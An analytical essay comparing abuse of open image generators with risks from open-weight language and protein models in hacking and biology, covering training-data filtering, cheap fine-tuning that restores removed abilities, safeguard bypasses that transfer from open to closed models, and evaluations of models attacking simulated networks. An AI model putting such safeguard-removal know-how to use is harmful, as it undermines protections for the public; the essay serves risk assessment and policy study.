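Very many people were willing to use image generators for abuse. Many were teenagers, most ran little risk of being caught, and Civitai's celebrity variants alone drew almost 15 million downloads. Far fewer people want to start an epidemic. The number willing to commit cybercrime is somewhere in between, because fraud and extortion pay. The image case is therefore a better guide to hacking for profit than to biological weapons, and treating "dangerous capabilities" as a single category hides this difference.

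Safety assessments do not show how many attackers of a given kind exist. Zhang (2026) found in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that these assessments routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. This would clarify what kind of attacker a test represents, but would not provide an estimate of their number.

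Making a harm easier to do may also increase the number of people willing to do it. Image generators and undressing apps drew in people who would never have learned photo editing. Easier attacks could likewise attract new attackers, although the wish to kill many people probably depends less on convenience than the wish to make a fake nude does.

Abuse images and biological designs also differ in how many hard steps separate a model's output from an injury. An abuse image is harmful as soon as somebody makes and shares it, whereas a biological design is only information. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* observed in 2023 that a terrorist group with thousands of AI-generated designs would still have to test each one in a laboratory to see whether it could be made and would stay stable enough to spread. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest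 that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that defences at later stages may work better than limits on information.

Some of these steps give authorities a chance to intervene. In a passage about synthetic DNA and similar material, a June letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) includes screening and tracing among the safeguards needed to stop people using AI to develop pathogens. By contrast, someone who makes abuse images at home has no supplier who might notice a suspicious order.

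These obstacles can shrink, however. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century. Suppliers may also fail to recognize a dangerous molecule they have never seen before. Seger and colleagues describe a tester who used GPT-4 before its release to generate the formula of a new molecule, then had the molecule delivered to their home. The account does not show that the molecule was dangerous, only that such a purchase can go through. Cyberattacks involve fewer physical steps because working malware is already a usable weapon, though the attacker still has to get it into a defended system.

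Stable Diffusion ran on home computers, so the need for computing power did little to limit image abuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Anyone who rents that computing power also deals with a company that may keep records, so they are less hidden than someone running an image generator at home.

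The need for computing power excludes many casual users, but not a small group with some money. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2's largest version cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. An attacker may also need very little output. An abuser who wants thousands of pictures must run the model thousands of times, but one serious weakness in a power grid's software might be enough to disrupt the grid.

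Defenders gained little from open image generators. A few could use them to build detection software, as the Foundation for American Innovation suggested, but a woman whose colleague wants to make fake nudes of her can't protect herself by having the same model. Software security is different, because a tool that finds a weakness also helps the software's owner fix it. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which language models improved a popular tool for testing open-source software. They assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and not lose their advantage as models improve.

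In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open-weight models to automate the search for weaknesses. Capabilities have changed a great deal since then. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns. Zhang also doubts that defenders will gain as much from open release as attackers, because defenders have to guard against every weakness while an attacker needs only one, and because defenders hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems that most need protection. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

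Seger and colleagues analyse the same dispute using five factors from work by Shevlane and Dafoe: whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many more people publication would lead to work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily fixes spread. Publishing details of ordinary software flaws often helps defenders, because they can usually write a patch and distribute it automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing highly capable AI models favours attackers, partly because the models' flaws are hard to find and harder to fix.

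This contradicts Kapoor and colleagues less than it seems to. They consider flaws in ordinary software, which an AI model might help to find, whereas much of the reasoning in Seger and colleagues concerns flaws in AI models themselves. A defender could benefit from the discovery of software flaws and still have no good response to the discovery of flaws in a model. Neither analysis settles the matter for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a patch.

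The last difference is how soon people notice misuse. Eshoo could write about abusive images a month after Stable Diffusion's release because people had posted them online, even though she called their full extent "unknowable". A hacker has good reason to keep an intrusion secret, and a group preparing a biological weapon might give no public sign until it used one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after developers have released the models and somebody has misused them. Each early incident with images was small enough to serve as a warning about the rest, but with more dangerous capabilities the first warning might be an attack that kills thousands.

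An open language model could be more dangerous than the image case suggests, partly because releasing it can weaken the safeguards on closed models, whose weights nobody outside the company holds. Seger and colleagues describe research in which access to the weights of open models helped researchers find ways around those models' safeguards, and the same methods worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

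### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. Expected harm is the number of people willing to attempt something, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each success does:

H = N × p × h

One unit of harm is the harm from one successful act of image abuse. All the numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that each person's success is independent of the others'.

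| Case | Willing people (N) | Chance of success (p) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm (H) | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image abuse | 100,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 90,000 | Practically zero |
| Severe attack, easier | 50 | 0.02 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 36% |
| Severe attack, harder | 50 | 0.002 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

Fifty people attempting a severe attack, with a 2% chance of success, can be expected to do slightly more harm than 100,000 people who nearly always succeed at image abuse. If their chance is 0.2%, they can be expected to do only a ninth as much. The comparison therefore depends on whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%, which nobody could work out from the history of Stable Diffusion.

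The history does help with one part of the chance of success, which can be split in two:

p = r × q

Here r is the chance that a person gets hold of a model without working safeguards, and q is the chance that someone who has such a model completes the remaining steps. Image generators suggest that r is close to 1 once a capable model is public, because one person removes the safeguards and others download the result. If q is 0.02, raising r from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected harm from 50,000 to 100,000. That increase matters, but q is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the image case doesn't reduce that uncertainty or provide any information about N or h.

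Better evidence on q would have to come from tests of the dangerous capability itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for example, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model for harmful tasks to see how capable it could become.

The table also gives total harm, but a decision about release depends on the harm that release adds. Suppose the fifty people would have had a 0.015 chance of success with closed models and older tools, and open release raises it to 0.02. The added harm is then 50 × 0.005 × 100,000, or 25,000, a quarter of the total. If they would have had almost no chance without the open model, nearly all of the 100,000 is added harm.

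### Whether society absorbed the harm

Some people could draw the opposite lesson, that if society coped with open image generators, it can cope with other open models. These generators have been available since 2022, millions of people use them for ordinary purposes, and governments and platforms have started to deal with the abuse. Khurana's comparison with Photoshop in October 2022 suggested a similar argument, but most of the evidence about the abuse came later.

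Society has coped with image generators in the sense that it has survived the harm, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it has adapted, and there is little sign that it has. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability. By that standard, society would have adapted if the same tools, equally widespread, now did less damage. But the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of realistic AI-generated abuse imagery were still rising in 2026, and the main British offences for makers and suppliers of abuse generators date from that year.

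It also matters who bore the harm. The adults targeted were overwhelmingly women, and children and survivors of earlier abuse bore much of the rest. Most people and nearly all institutions carried on as before because the harm fell on somebody else. Saying that society absorbed the harm treats the victims' losses as something others were entitled to impose on them. We can also infer little from this calm about an attack on hospitals or a power grid, which would hit the institutions that stayed intact this time.

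Punishing misuse afterwards, as Khurana proposes, has worked poorly even for images, since police often cannot find someone who runs a model at home. Legislators, platforms and dataset owners did correct some of their mistakes with image generators, and each correction could protect the next possible victim. Responding only after harm occurs is tolerable, if unjust, when each event does limited damage, but it fails when the first event does most of the damage, as an engineered epidemic might. This is less of a problem for ordinary cybercrime, because companies can restore backups, patch the weakness and prepare better for the next attack.

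A period without attacks after release would also be less reassuring than it looks. In the invented example, the chance that nobody succeeds is 90% if the expected harm is 10,000, and still 36% if it is 100,000. Seeing no attack should therefore raise an observer's odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only about two and a half. People who released such a model and saw no attack could easily conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

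Advocates of resilience don't have to rely on this optimistic reading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, and Toner wants governments to prepare during "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widespread. Both call for work on defences in advance. Tse and colleagues apply the same idea in their rule for release. They count a model as too dangerous when the risk it creates exceeds what society can absorb at the time, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later.

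Seger and colleagues, who favour restricting some models, also expect that developers could safely release these models once society is better protected. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to withhold the weights until defences are in place, as supporters of restriction want. Their critics doubt that anyone can withhold the weights for long enough, and would put the effort into the defences instead.

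## Tests of the comparison in cyberattack and biology models

If the image case is a good guide to more dangerous models, developers who filtered their training data should by now have weakened the dangerous ability, further training should have brought it back, and people should have shared the altered copies. Developers and researchers have tested the first two predictions on models that write code and models that process biological data. There is far less evidence on the third.

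### Hacking skill with and without the attack data

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight language model. It published the weights on 4 November. A model that writes code well can also write exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to take control of it. Moonshot therefore removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". About a week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware and finding software flaws, which may have encouraged Moonshot's caution.

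Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that both versions worked on recently disclosed flaws in real software with its usual protections switched on. Each version had the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. Kimi K3, the July model that K3.1 Pro builds on, solved 33.3%.

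The unfiltered version had gained 57 points on K3, and the filter removed about a sixth of that gain. The loss is also small when measured in attempts, as Creţu and colleagues did for image generators. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the two scores would mean success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of success would need six attempts instead of four. This is only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty. The unfiltered version also nearly completed the test, so the scores can't show how far apart the two versions would be on harder problems.

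The filter did change K3.1 Pro's rank among open-weight models. Constantin reports that V4.1-Flash, from the rival Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The filter left K3.1 Pro slightly weaker at hacking than DeepSeek's model, when it would otherwise have been stronger. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This defends the release by the standard of marginal risk, but it has the weakness of all such comparisons, since K3.1 Pro is still far better at writing exploits than the model Moonshot published in July. A closed model of equal skill is also less useful to an attacker, because its operator can refuse requests.

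### Why the filter removed so little

The small number of sexual variants people made of Stable Diffusion 2.0 seemed to show a much larger effect, but that number reflects what people chose to build, whereas Moonshot's scores measure what a model can do. A small loss of quality can drive away most users if something better is free. Moonshot's filter may similarly lead attackers to download DeepSeek's model instead.

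The two abilities also differ in kind. A model can't work out what a naked body looks like from pictures of clothed people, but writing an exploit is mostly ordinary programming: reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do with unexpected input, and trying again when an idea fails. Programmers do much the same when they fix a bug. Maier reports that the skill rose steadily as Moonshot trained the model further, and that Moonshot traced it to security material in the general data and security tasks in the later practice. But removing both left most of the skill in place, so general coding practice probably accounts for most of it.

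Wang and colleagues found that thoroughly erasing a visual concept also damages overlapping concepts. Hacking overlaps heavily with programming, so a developer who filtered much more strictly would probably lose some of the coding ability that customers want. Stability AI faced a milder version of this problem, because most lawful uses of an image generator don't need sexual pictures.

Removing known abuse images from LAION-5B is a closer parallel from the image case. Their removal would not stop a model from combining other things it had learned. A coding model can likewise put together an attack from things it learned separately, even if its training data contained no example of one.

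Moonshot's comparison also doesn't test filtering material about attacks out of the training data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version" of K3, meaning that the company trained an existing model further. K3.1 Pro presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about attacks. A model of this size never trained on such material might have scored well below 81%, but no developer appears to have published that experiment.

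### What outside testers found

No outside group appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill in the month after its weights came out, or checked whether further training would restore the missing 9.5 points. The best independent evidence concerns K3, which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined together in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

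One of their tests used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and gave credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This test is different from Moonshot's, so K3's similar score there (33.3%) is a coincidence, and K3.1 Pro's 81% can't be converted into a score on this one.

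The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate outside test, found K3 considerably more reliable over long tasks than earlier open-weight models, though K3 solved nothing in the hardest set.

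These scores are only indirect evidence of real harm. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers had made sure there was a way through it, and the model started with some access inside. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it initial access and directs it to attack. An attacker would still have to choose a victim, get in and avoid detection.

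The gap between K3 and the American models also matters less to an attacker than it seems to. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an outsider can't do. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. An open-weight model can therefore score lower than a closed one and still be more useful for misuse, as Stable Diffusion was next to DALL-E 2. The image case was a good guide here, and also in showing that some developers would leave users with few safeguards to remove. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the institute's tests of two other open-weight models.

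### Dangerous biology in language models

Filtering has worked better against specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. (Casper also co-wrote the 2022 essay that treated Stable Diffusion as a warning.) They trained some on all the available text and others on what remained after software removed documents on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents.

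The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge, so that nobody has to publish the dangerous kind. Random guessing would score about 25%, and the researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%. The filtered models had little of this knowledge but did as well as the unfiltered one in unrelated subjects. Their scores stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as many steps.

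This result is better than Moonshot's, and the difference between facts and skills probably explains much of the gap. A model that has never read about an unusual virus can't deduce the facts about it from general reasoning, but a model can apply general coding skill to a new flaw. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data from the beginning.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request or through a search tool. Similarly, Grok's users did not need to train it on a stranger's face because they could upload a photograph. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood the strongest attacks.

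The figure of 10,000 steps also overstates how secure the filter is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The paper adds that this assumes suitable training text is available, which it may not be, and that some people who want to misuse a model can't yet train one. Both the data and the skill are harder to obtain than in the image case, where adult pictures were easy to find and hobbyists shared tools that automated most of the work.

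Even the unfiltered model was far from dangerous. It had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and it got half the answers wrong on a test of textbook-style knowledge. The study shows that filtering can keep a kind of knowledge out of a model, but not how much safer this makes anyone, because nobody measured whether the unfiltered model would help a person make anything.

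In a 2025 study of worst-case risks, OpenAI trained its open-weight language model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result before publishing the original model. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

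A developer with OpenAI's staff and computing power can probably get more out of a model than most attackers, so this is a reasonable upper estimate for the time of release. It is less reliable for later years, because training methods improve and nobody can withdraw the weights. The study also measured performance on tests related to building a threat, not the laboratory work itself. Still, it ran a type of check that developers of open-weight video generators have apparently neglected, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

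### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from genes or proteins the way a language model learns from text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open left a large set of virus proteins out of its training data. These models are the nearest biological counterparts to Stable Diffusion 2.0, because their developers excluded a whole category of data and then published the weights.

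Researchers can't measure what the exclusion achieved in Evo 2, because there is no unfiltered copy to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the British institute, instead trained pairs of protein models that differed only in whether the training data included virus proteins. The largest had 3 billion parameters. The team tested whether each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, rank mutations in the same order as laboratory experiments had, and help predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

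Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for virus proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at ranking virus mutations, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the drop, and some families showed almost none.

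Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost about $80 for the largest model and much less for the small ones. Creţu and colleagues found almost exactly the same thing with image generators, so the image case was a better predictor here than in any of the other comparisons. In both cases, filtering weakened the model for people who used it as published but did little to stop someone who could train it further.

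The comparison with image generators predicted what would happen to the safeguard, but it is little help in judging the danger. A model that ranks mutations correctly has made a prediction about a protein. Turning that prediction into a weapon would still require laboratory work, which none of the tests covered.

### How soon open models catch up

Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2, and recent open-weight language models have trailed closed ones by about as long. UK AISI compared models' hacking skill on 70 separate tasks and in simulated networks. It concluded in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and counted the days since a public closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score.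 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Ability compared | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI, June 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
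| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo (weights December 2026) | 175 days |

The gap is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

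The gap gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with a strong closed model before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. But a few months is a short time for an organisation with old software, and UK AISI cautions that the trend may not hold. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded, and its comparison doesn't show how fast open-weight models will match them.

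The institute also warns against applying its estimate to other abilities, and there seems to be no similar estimate for biology, which is an important gap in the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic said in 2025 it "could not rule out" that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons, including biological ones. If open-weight models lag behind closed models by the same amount of time in biology as in hacking, some would have reached that level by early 2026.

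### Who can run them

The image case is most misleading about hardware. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters and runs on a home computer. In 2022, a teenager with a gaming computer could make fake nudes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many. Even compressed to half a byte each, its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, and a good home graphics card has only a few tens of gigabytes of memory, so that teenager can't run Kimi K3 at home.

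They could rent access to one, though. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models at advertised prices, according to UK AISI, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These prices weaken the argument by Tse and colleagues that the size of the largest models confines the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. Size still makes those models harder to alter, and most users depend on a company that runs the model and could watch for misuse. Attackers who want to avoid such a company need their own data-centre hardware, which offenders with image generators never needed.

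Specialised biology models are much closer in size to Stable Diffusion than large hacking models are. The largest that Maiwald and colleagues trained would fit on a home graphics card, so hardware requirements do little to prevent misuse, and the main obstacle is the laboratory work. An attacker using a large hacking model has little physical work to do but needs a great deal of computing power or a hosting company that doesn't check how customers use its machines.

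### Whether people share altered versions

Researchers could count the image generator variants that people shared on Civitai, but no comparable count seems to exist for models altered to help with hacking or biology. The studies of filtering show that one person could cheaply restore a missing ability and share the altered model, but not that anyone has done so or how many people would want it.

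People may share variants of cyberattack and biology models less than they shared variants of image generators. Civitai's users shared theirs openly because the site allowed it and many of them saw their hobby as harmless, whereas a criminal group with a good hacking model gains from keeping it private. But many people have reasons unrelated to crime for wanting a model that never refuses a request, and an attacker could also use any version they publish.

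Hosting platforms could, with little effort, search the descriptions of altered copies of K3.1 Pro, as Hawkins and colleagues did with image models. They could count how many uploaders advertise weaker refusals or better hacking skills, and how often people download the files.
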